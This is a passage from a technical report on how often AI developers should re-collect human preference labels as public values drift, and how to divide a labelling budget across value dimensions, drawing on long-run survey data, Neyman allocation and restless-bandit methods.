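Opinion surveys, unlike the two-week kidney studies, can show how values change over decades. Interviewers for the General Social Survey (GSS) have asked American adults many of the same questions since 1972. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) measured change in 283 GSS variables up to 2018. For the typical variable, the year of the interview and the respondent's year of birth together account for only about 3% of the variation in answers.

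A few attitudes moved a long way:

| Attitude | Change | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Marijuana should be legal | 17% in 1987, 67% in 2018 | 1.6 |
| Same-sex sex is "not wrong at all" (change within birth cohorts) | Up 30 points from 1990 to 2018 | 1.1 |
| Extramarital sex is always wrong | 69% in 1976, 84% in 2018 | 0.4 |

A value can evidently be in the news for decades without changing much. Hout ranks views on abortion 237th of the 283 variables for total change and views on gun regulation 251st, although both issues are central to American political conflict.

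Even the fast changes are too small to detect between quarterly rounds of labels. With 500 comparisons per value, the difference between two rounds has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Support for legal marijuana took almost four years to move that far, or 0.4 points per quarter. Disapproval of extramarital sex would take about 17 years. If people's preferences about AI answers change at similar speeds, quarterly rounds of this size would mostly measure the same preferences again.

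Some attitudes, however, change quickly. The share of Americans who thought the country spent too little on the military rose from 11% as the Vietnam War wound down to 60% in 1980, then fell again by the mid-1980s.

### Generations and changes of mind

A population's average can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger ones with different views take their place. Hout found that differences between birth cohorts exceeded change within them for 195 of the 283 variables (69%). For example, in the early 1970s, 62% of Americans born before 1915 thought premarital sex was always wrong, while 51% of those born in 1954 thought it was not wrong at all. Each cohort's views hardly changed afterwards.

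Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, looked for changes of mind directly, using GSS panels whose members gave three interviews over four years. If people change their minds for good, their second answer should predict the third better than their first answer does. If they only waver around a fixed view, both earlier answers should predict it equally well. With $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ for the three answers, the model is

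$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\big[\varphi\, y_2 + (1-\varphi)\, y_1\big].$$

A $\varphi$ of 0.5 means people return to a settled view, and a value near 1 means changes last. The other parameter, $\beta$, measures how consistent people's answers are overall.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change in 75 of 183 survey items (about 40%), and little in most of the rest. One question asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews, and 147 of those gave the new answer again in the third. If all 257 had only been wavering, about 129 would have repeated the new answer by chance, so Kiley and Vaisey count the other 18, under 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. That count is probably too low. If everyone who had really changed kept the new answer and half of the others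 repeated it by chance, then 37 people, or 1.6% of the sample, had really changed.

Other analyses also find that the changes are small, though they describe them differently. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) applied a different test to 536 combinations of question and panel. A model of settled views fitted better in 71% of them, and a model of lasting change in 16%. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used longer panels from five countries and found that adults do change persistently. But *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) put Lersch's average change at about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If everyone moved that far in the same direction, an even split would become roughly 53 to 47. In the same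 paper's analysis of 609 items, random fluctuation accounted for more than four times as much variance as lasting individual change.

Conclusions about how attitudes change can depend heavily on the method, as research on marijuana shows. Kiley and Vaisey attribute the recent shift mainly to generational replacement. Hout finds that support rose substantially within cohorts, and that people born after the 1950s differ little from those born in 1954. The disagreement most likely comes from a limitation that Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge. If everybody moves the same way at once, the movement appears in their model's constant $\alpha$ and not in $\varphi$. Their panels also cover only 2006 to 2014. A low $\varphi$ is therefore good evidence that people kept their positions relative to one another, but weaker evidence that nobody changed.

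Attitudes toward gay rights are the clearest exception to the general stability. All six GSS items on the subject showed lasting individual change, during years when leading politicians were publicly changing their own positions.

### New annotators or the same ones

When values shift because one generation replaces another, developers need new annotators. Suppose that over ten years, 12% of a population dies and the same number of young adults replaces them. If those who died gave a value a weight of 0.2 and the newcomers give it 0.7, the population's average weight rises by 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06, although nobody has changed their mind. A developer who kept asking the same annotators would find no change. But the labels from everyone still alive would remain valid, so the developer would only need labels from the newcomers and could then reweight the age groups to match the current population.

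When people change their minds, their old labels become misleading, and the developer has to ask them again. A rotating panel, like the one the General Social Survey ran from 2006 to 2014, re-interviews some earlier participants while recruiting new ones.

It also helps to know who is most likely to change. Among the 108 items with any evidence of lasting change, Kiley and Vaisey found a consistent age difference for 22, and in most of those, people under about 30 changed more. They found evidence of lasting change in whether people describe themselves as liberal or conservative only among people under 30. Edelmann and colleagues found that, on more than 80% of GSS items, lasting change explained a larger share of the differences among people without a college degree than among graduates. They caution that age or class could explain the gap, but a panel made up mostly of graduates may well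 underestimate how fast the public is changing.

A chatbot's users can turn over much faster than a population does. If a company launches in a new country or adds a version for schools, the average weight its users give a value could shift within months, even if nobody's values change. Asking the existing annotators again wouldn't reveal this shift.

Values also change in different directions in different countries. The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, includes a question about whether obedience is an important quality in children. Between the first and latest times the question was asked, agreement fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. In a sample with equal numbers from both countries, agreement would have gone from 35.5% to 33.5%, and a scheme that tracked only this average would have classed obedience as a stable value. Across the survey, views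 on tolerance and self-expression diverged most, especially between rich Western countries and the rest. A developer with users in many countries therefore needs separate estimates of drift for at least the main regions.

### Fixed intervals

The simplest schedule repeats the same questions at regular intervals. With 50 values and 500 comparisons for each, it takes 100,000 comparisons a year if repeated quarterly, 25,000 if repeated annually, and 12,500 if repeated every two years. It can detect unexpected changes because it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about what is changing.

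Asking more often also produces more false alarms. Suppose the developer flags any value whose change since the last round would occur by chance only 5% of the time. Even if nothing changes, the developer will flag about 2.5 of the 50 values a year with annual rounds and about ten with quarterly rounds. Each false alarm might lead the developer to collect extra labels or, worse, retrain the model on noise.

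Fixed rounds can miss a swing that comes and goes between them. A survey in 1973 and another in the late 1980s would have missed most of the surge in support for military spending. Fixed rounds can also miss slow, steady change if the developer compares each round only with the one before. In a typical quarter or year, support for marijuana moved by less than 6 points, but over three decades it moved by 50. The developer can catch such change without collecting new data by also comparing each round with the first, or by fitting a trend through all of them.

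In a fixed set of questions, some eventually stop being informative. In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the GSS dropped the question. This saved interview time but left the survey unable to detect a reversal. The GSS combines a core of repeated questions with modules on particular topics, and many questions entered the core after first appearing in a module (Marsden, Smith and Hout, 2020). A labelling programme could likewise use modules to try out new values before committing to track them.

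### Intervals set by past change

A developer can save labels by asking less often about values that have changed little. Suppose that a weight wanders at random, so that the variance of its distance from the last measured value grows by $q$ each month. If the developer can tolerate an extra variance of $V$, the interval between rounds is

$$T = \frac{V}{q}.$$

Let $V$ be 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 in the weight. If $q$ is 0.0016 per month for emoji and 0.0004 per month for medical confidentiality, the developer should ask about emoji every 6.25 months and about confidentiality every 25 months. Questions about emoji come up four times as often because their $q$ is four times as large. The weight on emoji typically drifts only twice as far in a year, though, because $q$ is a variance.

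A value's significance affects the interval through $V$. A wrong weight on confidentiality could do serious harm, so the developer might accept a typical error of only 0.05 there. $V$ is then 0.0025, and the interval falls to 6.25 months, the same as for emoji.

If a weight moves steadily in one direction at speed $v$, the error reaches the tolerated size after $\sqrt{V}/v$ months, so the developer needs to ask only twice as often about a value that moves twice as fast. Steady movement is also easier to handle because the developer can project it forward between rounds.

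The difficult part is estimating $q$. Two rounds differ partly because of measurement error, and the developer has to subtract that first. If two estimates of a weight $T$ months apart differ by $d$ and have standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$, a rough estimate is

$$\hat q = \frac{d^2 - s_1^2 - s_2^2}{T}.$$

Suppose the estimates are a year apart and differ by 0.15, each with a standard error of 0.09. Then $\hat q$ is (0.0225 − 0.0162) / 12, or about 0.0005, and the interval is 19 months. Without subtracting 0.0162, the interval would be about 5 months, and the developer would ask more than three times as often because of noise. A $\hat q$ from a single pair of rounds is very unreliable and can be negative, so averaging over many rounds or over groups of similar values is better.

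Past rates of change can be a good guide to the next several years. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (Charlesworth and Banaji, 2022) analysed more than 7.1 million tests taken by American visitors to a research website between 2007 and 2020. Some tests measured implicit bias, which researchers infer from how quickly people sort words and pictures. Implicit bias about sexuality fell by 65% and about race by 26%, while bias about age, disability and body weight hardly changed. Trends from 2017 to 2020 largely followed forecasts based on the earlier years, despite political turmoil. The visitors chose to take the tests, so they don't represent the whole population.

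A sequel, *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V. Increase in bias from 2021-2024*, reports that bias rose after its long decline. A developer who had projected the old trend forward would have got the direction wrong. The intervals would have been more reliable, since $q$ measures how far a weight moves, regardless of direction, and values that had been changing quickly would still have been asked about often.

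The greater danger is a value that has been stable for so long that its estimated $q$ is close to zero, because the formula then gives an interval of decades. In the GSS, racial resentment among Americans as a whole hardly changed for years and then fell by 0.3 standard deviations after about 2014. A maximum interval, say two years, limits how long such a change can go unnoticed. If the programme asks about 10 fast-changing values twice a year and the other 40 every two years, still with 500 comparisons each time, it needs 20,000 labels a year.

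### Collection triggered by events

The third approach is to wait for a sign that values are changing, such as a new law, a surge in news coverage or a shift in tone on social media. Yeh and colleagues cite earlier research on tracking opinion through social media and on tipping points, at which a social norm changes quickly. Monitoring text is much cheaper than paying annotators, and this approach needs almost no labels in quiet periods.

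The survey evidence partly supports this. Vaisey and Kiley conclude that the circumstances that produce lasting change are rare and seem confined to major public events. But the stable trends from 2017 to 2020 suggest that many major events have no lasting effect. Because real shifts are rare, most alarms will be false even if the monitoring is fairly good. Suppose a developer checks 50 values every month, each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and two values a year really shift. There will be about 30 false alarms a year and at most two true ones. If each alarm leads to 500 new comparisons, the false alarms use 15,000 labels a year, which removes most of the saving over a schedule based on past rates.

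An alarm is also likely to go off when opinion is furthest from normal. A developer who measured attitudes to military spending in 1980 and then waited for the next alarm would have trained models on a temporary peak in support. A survey round triggered by an alarm therefore needs a follow-up some months later, and it is safer not to change the model much until the follow-up confirms the shift.

Triggers are worst at detecting slow change such as generational replacement, which produces no event for a monitor to detect. They can also miss changes of mind on issues that get little attention. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change in views on premarital sex, the ideal number of children and whether children should think for themselves, none of which was especially prominent at the time. Social media may also over-represent people with strong opinions, who are not necessarily the ones changing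 their minds.

For these reasons, outside signals seem better used to move a scheduled round earlier than to replace the schedule. If a court rules on privacy a year before the next privacy round, the developer can ask about privacy right away and repeat the questions six months later. If no signal appears, the developer still runs a round when the maximum interval ends.

### Repeated surveys about AI

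The evidence so far is about sex, drugs, politics and religion. People's preferences about AI answers may change at a different pace, and public surveys on AI have only begun to collect the repeated measurements needed to find out.

The closest to a regular programme is Global Dialogues, run by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which gathers public input on AI. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* describes seven rounds, one every other month, with more than 6,000 people across 70 countries. Another CIP review, *Democracy and AI*, counts six dialogues and over 10,000 participants in 2025, so the totals are uncertain. In one round, CIP surveyed a stratified sample of 1,000 people from around 70 countries. The original plan, described in CIP's *Global Dialogues*, was for sessions of 15 to 60 minutes that combine topical questions with benchmark questions repeated in every round.

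A sample of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for one round and 4 to 5 points for the difference between two. That is enough to detect a large global shift, but an average of 14 people per country is far too few to detect a divergence like the one between Australia and Pakistan. Cost is less of an obstacle. The Collective Intelligence Project estimates that its first pilot, in which 1,200 people worked through forty questions, was 10 to 100 times cheaper than traditional methods, which cost from $1–2 million for an in-person deliberative poll to over $10 million for a global assembly.

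Some of the results are directly about how an AI should behave. 73.1% of participants supported actively discouraging children from becoming attached to AI, and 28% agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated that this would be better. Repeating these questions could show whether such views are changing. But most of the published findings are about use and trust, and those findings don't show how people would trade off honesty against tact in an actual answer.

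The polling company Gallup is collecting broader data. According to Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, its 2026 World Poll covers awareness, use and attitudes in more than 140 countries, where no standardised global data existed before. One year of results gives a baseline but not a rate of change, so a developer deciding how often to ask people again about their preferences for AI has to start with a guess and revise it.

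There are reasons to guess high. Most people formed their views on sex and religion when they were young, but many first used a chatbot as adults and may still be working out what they want from it. Chatbots also keep changing, so a question about whether an AI is too cautious will refer to a different model every few months. The GSS has a similar case. Its item with the strongest sign of lasting change was confidence in the executive branch of government, and that sign was strong only in the panel whose first two interviews fell on either side of a change of president, so people were answering the same question about a different administration.

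A developer can separate changes in people from changes in the models by showing the same pairs of answers in every round. If choices on those pairs stay the same while opinions of current models shift, the models have probably changed more than the people. An old answer's score may still fall without any change in how much people care about any value, because an answer that seemed impressive two years ago may look poor to someone used to better ones.

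## Dividing a labelling budget among dimensions

When a round is due, the developer must decide how many labels to collect for each dimension. Survey statisticians solved a simpler form of this problem in 1934, and their solution extends to values that drift. The extended formula is easy to compute, but it depends on drift rates that developers rarely know, and one wrong rate can leave a dimension without labels for years.

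### Neyman allocation

Suppose a survey has to estimate average yearly spending on books in a region with 8,000 townspeople and 2,000 villagers. Spending has a standard deviation of \$10 in the town and \$40 in the villages. Dividing 100 interviews in proportion to population puts 80 in the town and 20 in the villages. Neyman allocation instead makes the number of interviews in each group proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation. Since 8,000 × 10 equals 2,000 × 40, each group gets 50 interviews, and the standard error of the regional average falls from \$2.00 to \$1.60.

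Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, derive the rule one observation at a time. A group of size $N$ with spread $S$ and $n$ observations contributes an amount proportional to $N^2S^2/n$ to the variance of the average. One more observation reduces that by

$$\frac{N^2S^2}{n(n+1)}.$$

Giving each new observation to the group with the largest reduction produces the best whole-number allocation at every budget. The reduction shrinks quickly as $n$ grows, so even if one group is large and varied, another group will eventually have the largest reduction and receive the next observation.

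For preference dimensions, importance takes the place of group size. Let $m_k$ be the importance of dimension $k$, on whichever measure of significance the developer has chosen. It is separate from $w_k$, the weight that people give the dimension. If one label on dimension $k$ has standard deviation $s_k$, the total error to minimise is

$$\sum_k m_k^2\,\frac{s_k^2}{n_k}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n_k \propto m_k s_k .$$

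The formula squares each importance, so a developer who starts from estimates of harm should take their square roots to get the importances. If an error of a given size does 25 times as much harm on confidentiality as on brevity, confidentiality has five times the importance of brevity.

The spreads are unknown before anyone collects labels. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI models, suggests taking a few observations from every group, estimating the spreads from them, and dividing the rest of the budget using Neyman's formula. This can fail badly if the first batch is small. In a group where 2% of answers are "yes", two labels will agree 96% of the time. When they agree, the estimated spread is zero, and a rule that uses this estimate without correction gives the group no more labels.

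Morikawa and colleagues measured the damage this does when estimating a text classifier's error rate on online comments in five groups. With 2,000 labels, a rule that relied only on its current estimates put an average of 1,506 in a group that should have had about 703. Its squared error was 34 times that of the ideal allocation, while an equal split was only 21% worse than ideal. Their own method randomly draws a plausible spread for each group, from a range that is wider when the group has few labels, and gives the next label to the group with the largest gain under those draws. It stayed within about 8% of the ideal. In a separate simulation with continuous outcomes, starting with five labels per group instead of two brought the first rule within 2% of the ideal.

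Neyman-style allocation has shown smaller gains on human preference labels. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) grouped pairs of answers by an AI judge's score and used the judge's predicted probabilities to estimate how much people's choices would vary within each group. Across eight tests on three preference datasets, Neyman-style allocation changed the squared error by between −7% and +4% compared with allocating labels in proportion to group size, and reduced it in only four tests. Even the best possible allocation would have reduced it by only 11% in the most favourable test. The gains are probably small because the standard deviation of a two-way choice, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, falls only from 0.5 when people split evenly to 0.3 when they split 90 to 10.

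The same team found much larger effects, in both directions, when it measured whether the evidence AI systems cited supported their answers. Across 19 systems, the change in squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the judge rated one group of answers as almost certainly well supported, so the rule cut that group from 25 labels to five, although people found 23% of those answers unsupported. Reusing the first batch of labels in the final estimate also made the results look more certain than they were. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94% of the time. A developer who used such intervals to look for drift would get extra false alarms.

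*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) had more success on a knowledge exam. It used a small model's uncertainty to predict where a larger model's results would vary, which reduced squared error by about 16% compared with uniform sampling. The groups in all these studies are sets of questions, answers or comments, not values, so the percentages may not transfer. Trusting a poor estimate of the spread is probably still risky when the groups are values.

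### Counting what is already known

Neyman's formula does not account for what was learned in earlier rounds. A developer who ran a round last year already knows some of the weights well, and the following steps take that into account.

1. Bring the old estimates up to date. The last round left the weight on dimension $k$ with a variance of $P_k$. If the weight wanders at random, and $q_k$ is the variance it has gained since then, the variance is now $P_k + q_k$.
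2. Switch from variance to precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Precisions are convenient because they add. If one label has variance $s^2$, then $n_k$ labels add $n_k/s^2$, and the remaining variance is
$$R_k = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{P_k+q_k}+\dfrac{n_k}{s^2}} .$$
3. Write the total error as $\sum_k m_k^2 R_k$.
4. Work out the gain from one more label, which is approximately $m_k^2R_k^2/s^2$. At the best allocation, this gain is the same for every dimension that receives labels. If it weren't, moving a label from a dimension with a small gain to one with a large gain would reduce the total.
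5. Equal gains mean that $m_kR_k$ is the same for all those dimensions, so each must end the round with a precision of $c\,m_k$, for some common number $c$. Subtract the precision it already has, and multiply by $s^2$ to convert the shortfall into labels:

$$n_k = s^2\max\!\Big(0,\; c\,m_k-\frac{1}{P_k+q_k}\Big).$$

The developer sets $c$ so that the counts use up the budget. Each dimension then gets enough labels to raise its precision to a level proportional to its importance, and any dimension already above that level gets none.

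The following example uses illustrative figures, including 300 labels and $s^2 = 1$. The standard-error formula for weights gives this variance for one comparison between closely matched answers that differ by two points on the dimension.

| Dimension | Importance | Precision before | Labels by importance alone | Labels by the formula | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 200 | 120 | 56 | 256 |
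| Confidentiality | 0.3 | 50 | 90 | 142 | 192 |
| Tact | 0.2 | 25 | 60 | 103 | 128 |
| Brevity | 0.1 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

To find $c$, we first assume that all four dimensions get labels. The importances add up to 1 and the existing precisions to 375, so $c$ = 300 + 375 = 675. Brevity would then need 67.5 − 100 = −32.5 labels, which is impossible, so it gets none. For the other three, $c$ = (300 + 275) / 0.9 ≈ 639, which gives the counts in the table. They add up to 301 because of rounding.

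Accuracy is the most important dimension but gets only the third-largest number of labels, because its weight is already well known. Confidentiality gets the most, since it is nearly as important and the developer knows much less about it. An even split of 75 labels each would make the total error 17% higher. Matching the formula's error with 300 labels would take about 400 labels if they were split evenly, or about 365 if they were divided by importance alone.

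These savings assume that each label informs one dimension, which understates what a good comparison can do. They also look only one round ahead.

### When the drift rate is wrong

Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that tracking preferences is hard when it is unclear which values to prioritise and how often they change. The formula requires a number for each value's importance and another for its drift rate. Developers can debate the importance, but the drift rate is a fact about people, and estimates of it from one or two rounds are very unreliable.

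If the developer overestimates how fast the weight on tact is changing, tact gets extra labels, and after a few rounds those labels show that the weight has hardly moved. An underestimate can go undetected because the dimension may get no new labels. Suppose brevity's precision of 100 comes from a variance of 0.008 after the last round plus an assumed drift of 0.002. If the real drift was 0.05, the variance is 0.058 and brevity should get 42 labels, but it gets none, so the developer collects no evidence that the assumed drift is wrong.

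The assumed drift adds to brevity's variance each round. With $c$ near 639, brevity qualifies for labels once its variance passes 0.0157, which takes three more rounds at a drift of 0.002 a round. With an assumed drift of 0.0001 it would take 57 rounds, or about 14 years if rounds are quarterly, and with an assumed drift of zero brevity would never qualify. As with the intervals between rounds, the values most at risk of going without labels are those with a long record of stability.

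Developers can also mistake noise in people's responses for drift in their values. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) proves that a decision-maker should explore more in response to drift, because there is something new to learn, and less in response to noise, because noise makes a new observation less valuable. In simulations, a program that treated noise as drift explored the noisiest options 2.6 times as often as one that estimated the two separately.

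The allocation formula behaves a little differently, because its aim is to estimate weights and not to collect rewards. If labels on dimension $k$ have their own standard deviation $s_k$, the count becomes

$$n_k = c\,m_k s_k-\frac{s_k^2}{P_k+q_k}$$

or zero if that is negative. Holding $c$ fixed, confidentiality gets 142 labels when $s_k$ is 1, 183 when it is 2, 125 when it is 3 and none when it is 4. Moderate noise calls for more labels to compensate, as in Neyman's formula, but very noisy labels add too little precision to be worth buying. For a value on which people answer erratically, better questions may be a wiser purchase than more answers.

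### Floors, random shares and rotation

The simplest protection against a wrong drift rate is to set a minimum number of labels for every dimension. If the minimum is 20, brevity gets 20 and the formula divides the remaining 280 among accuracy (47), confidentiality (135) and tact (98). If the drift rates were right, this minimum raises the total error by 2.3%. The developer could cancel that increase by buying 13 more labels, about 4% of the budget. Fewer than 20 are needed because the labels on brevity still reduce the error somewhat.

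If brevity's real drift was 0.05, the floor can lower the total error by 13%, provided the developer weights the new labels correctly against the old estimate. If the developer keeps trusting the old estimate as much as before, the reduction is only about 6%.

With a floor this small, changes take a long time to detect. Twenty labels estimate a weight with a standard error of 0.22, so brevity's weight would have to move by about 0.5 before a single round showed a clear change from the old estimate. A real drift of 0.05 corresponds to a typical movement of only 0.22. Pooling the floor labels from five rounds would lower the detectable change to about 0.3. With 50 dimensions, a floor of 20 also takes 1,000 labels a round, so a small budget may not cover a floor large enough to be useful.

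Alternatively, the developer can reserve a share of the budget, say 10%, and assign those labels to dimensions at random. This is less reliable for coverage than setting a minimum for each dimension. If 100 labels are assigned at random across 50 dimensions, about seven dimensions will get none, while a minimum of two labels each uses the same number of labels and covers every dimension. The advantage of random assignment is that it doesn't depend on what the developer believed beforehand. Because every dimension had the same chance of selection, the developer can use this small sample to check whether the targeted labels have given a distorted picture.

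A developer can get more precise readings from a small budget by rotating which values it asks about in each round. Instead of collecting 50 labels on a value every quarter, it can collect 200 once a year and spend the other quarters on other values. The yearly cost is the same, but the margin of error of each reading falls from 14 percentage points to 7. The developer may learn of a change up to a year late, but this seems a worthwhile trade for values that change slowly.

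Rotation can also work across people, so that each person answers only some of the questions. Educational testers developed this as multiple matrix sampling, in which each person gets a random sample of the items. A related method, the split questionnaire, restricts which questions go to whom, usually by dividing them into blocks. Researchers paid it little attention until two simulation studies in 1995, according to a literature review from NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering. *The Performance of Multiple Imputation in Social Surveys with Missing Data* lists the European Values Study of 2017 and the 2012 background questionnaire of PISA, the international school assessment, among large surveys that have left out questions by design.

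Suppose a developer divides 50 values into ten blocks of five, with one question per value. Everyone answers a core block and two of the other nine, so each person answers 15 questions. If each question takes about a minute, the session falls from 50 minutes to 15. With 900 people, the core questions get 900 answers each and the others get 200 each. Shorter sessions should also improve the answers. A report from NCSES describes mixed evidence on whether long surveys discourage people from responding, but clearer evidence that answers become less accurate as the number of questions grows.

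The method makes the estimate for each question less precise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which considered it for its survey of household spending, notes that estimates may become less efficient when fewer people answer each question. Comparisons between blocks lose even more precision. In the example, only 25 people answer any given pair of blocks outside the core, too few to show whether people who care more about privacy have come to care less about tact.

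Survey researchers fill such gaps by imputation, predicting the missing answers from the ones each person gave. GESIS's *Split Questionnaire Designs as a clever way to make surveys shorter* describes a core that includes the questions most strongly correlated with the rest, because they help to predict the missing answers. Imputation is riskier for detecting drift, because if privacy and autonomy have always risen and fallen together, the predicted answers will preserve that pattern even after people start to separate them. A developer can use imputed answers to study how values relate but shouldn't count them as new labels.

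### Bandits whose options change unseen

Computer scientists study a similar problem called the multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each play earns money and provides information. In a restless bandit, the machines also change while nobody plays them, just as the weight on a value can change while nobody asks about it.

Dance and Silander (2017), in *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems*, study a problem very close to the labelling one. Several quantities drift independently, and an observer can measure only a few of them well at a time. Their original motivation was monitoring parking on many city streets with a limited number of portable cameras. For a single quantity with a cost per measurement, they prove that the best policy is to measure whenever the variance exceeds a fixed threshold,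 much as brevity qualifies for labels once its variance passes 0.0157.

When there are several quantities, each one gets a score called a Whittle index, and the observer measures those with the highest scores. *Scheduling Kalman Filters in Continuous Time* (2008) explains the index as the tax on measurement at which the observer would be indifferent between measuring the quantity and not measuring it, counting future gains as well as immediate ones.

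The one-round formula gives somewhat too many labels to fast-changing values, because it ignores that labels on slow-changing values stay useful for longer. Counting future gains corrects this bias. Suppose the weights on two dimensions both have a variance of 0.02, and 50 labels would reduce either to 0.01. Drift adds 0.001 a round to the variance of one and 0.02 to that of the other. If both get 50 labels in the following round anyway, the first batch still leaves the slow dimension's variance 0.0031 lower after that round than it would otherwise be, but the fast one's only 0.0013 lower. Yeh and colleagues' emphasis on rapidly changing values has the same bias.

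The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Dance and Silander treat the drift and noise variances as known, so their method gives no protection against a wrong drift rate. Finding even an approximately optimal policy for restless bandits is computationally intractable in general. The Whittle index often performs very well in numerical tests, but existing proofs that it approaches the optimum as the number of options grows don't cover quantities that vary continuously, such as weights.

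Other researchers assume less. In Slivkins and Upfal's *Adapting to a Changing Environment*, the algorithm plays the current leader at least every other round and marks another option as "suspicious" once random drift has had time to close the gap between them. Because random drift grows with the square root of time, an option twice as far behind can wait four times as long. The main results require upper limits on the drift rates, though an extension relaxes this. *Learning in A Changing World* (Liu, Liu and Zhao, 2010) allows unknown dynamics but measures success against a player who knows which options are best overall and always plays those. That standard is too weak for a developer who needs to follow changes.

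Methods for sudden jumps most resemble floors and random shares. An ordinary bandit algorithm soon stops playing options that look poor, so it is slow to notice if one of them improves. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) therefore spends a fixed share of plays uniformly on all options, which it calls "crucial". Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, use the share to try every option in turn at regular intervals. With 50 options and a 10% share, the algorithm tries each option once every 500 plays. Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024), in *Diminishing Exploration*, set the forced share without needing to know how many changes to expect.

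The guarantees of Huang and colleagues assume that changes exceed some minimum size and are far enough apart for the algorithm to detect each one before the next. A slow generational shift meets neither condition. The algorithm also discards its data on every option after detecting any change, which would be wasteful when labels cost a dollar or more each. Guarantees for very long runs can also mean little in practice. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that the change detector in one earlier method with good theoretical guarantees doesn't trigger in runs shorter than 143 billion plays. A labelling programme might have four rounds a year, so it is safer to borrow the forced share from this literature than to rely on its theorems.

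### Who sets the importances

The importances are inputs to the formula, and small changes to them can decide whether the developer asks about a value. If the importance of brevity rises from 0.1 to 0.2 in the example, it gets 23 labels instead of none. If the developer lowers the importance of confidentiality from 0.3 to 0.05, its count falls from 142 to zero. In either case, the resulting table looks neutral even though it depends on the importances chosen.

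The developer will usually set these importances, because it pays for the labels and runs the model, but it also has an interest in the result. A company that would find strict confidentiality expensive has a reason to rate it as less important. If the company then collects no labels on confidentiality, nobody will have evidence that the public has come to care more about it. A panel of users or outside experts could set the importances instead, though it would still have to decide how much weight to give minority concerns.

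Publishing the importances before each round would make this kind of influence easier to detect. If the precisions, drift rates, label variances and floor were published too, anyone could recompute the counts and see which values got no labels and why. Fixing the numbers in advance would also stop a developer from adjusting them after seeing the answers. For model evaluation, Morikawa and colleagues similarly recommend minimum quotas, published label counts and a list of subgroup results chosen beforehand, because an allocation that minimises one overall error can neglect groups that matter for fairness or safety.

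If the developer publishes how the labelling budget is divided, interest groups may start campaigning over the shares. That still seems better than leaving the choice to the developer alone, since the groups would at least be arguing in public about a decision that affects everyone who uses the model.

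## Choosing the comparisons and the people to ask

Once the allocation rule has assigned 142 labels to confidentiality, the developer has to decide which comparisons to show and who should judge them. Drawing pairs of answers at random would waste many of the labels. Most pairs don't differ on confidentiality, and those that do usually differ in length, tone and accuracy too, so the developer learns little about any one of these qualities from an overall label.

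*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) illustrates how ambiguous a binary preference label is. For each of about 18,000 choices from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a language model listed preferences that could explain the choice. For instance, a voter who picked a one-line piece of code may like conciseness, or may have noticed that the longer version had a bug.

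With enough labels, a regression can separate these explanations, but the extra differences make each label less informative. A one-sided comparison provides little information, as does a rubric criterion that nearly every answer passes. Suppose two answers differ by one point on tact, but one is so much more accurate that its total reward is 3 higher. The developer would need about 5.5 times as many of these labels as labels from close comparisons to estimate the weight on tact equally well.

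### Writing answers that differ

A model's ordinary answers may rarely differ on the value in question. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper behind the Community Alignment dataset. They used two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and "survival" (economic and physical security) versus "self-expression" (individual autonomy). They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four answers to everyday requests, three of them selected to span one of the dimensions. In every country, people's choices covered a wide range on both dimensions. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values.

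A set of four ordinary answers from one model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival answer 30% of the time. Making the model's word choice more random did not reliably help. Asking for all four answers in a single request and telling the model that they should represent diverse values raised the figures to 60% and 53%, although the request never named those two values. An AI judge with an accuracy of 80–91% classified the answers, so the percentages are approximate, but the increase is too large for such errors to explain.

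A developer interested in one value can be more specific and ask for two replies of equal length and warmth, one that reveals a patient's diagnosis to a relative and one that withholds it. An AI judge can then check the pair. The judge in *DCRM* (2025) picks the three main differences between two answers from a list of more than 30 features, and a developer could discard any pair where confidentiality isn't one of the three. The main risk is that the replies become caricatures. If no real chatbot would write either one, people's choice between them may poorly predict how they would judge the replies they actually get.

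### Asking about what earlier answers left unclear

By the second round, the developer will know some weights well and others badly, and the best next question depends on which ones are poorly known. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug carefully away from a laptop but pay little attention to a bystander. The robot could then wrongly infer that distance from people doesn't matter. The paper's method uses preference comparisons to correct such mistakes.

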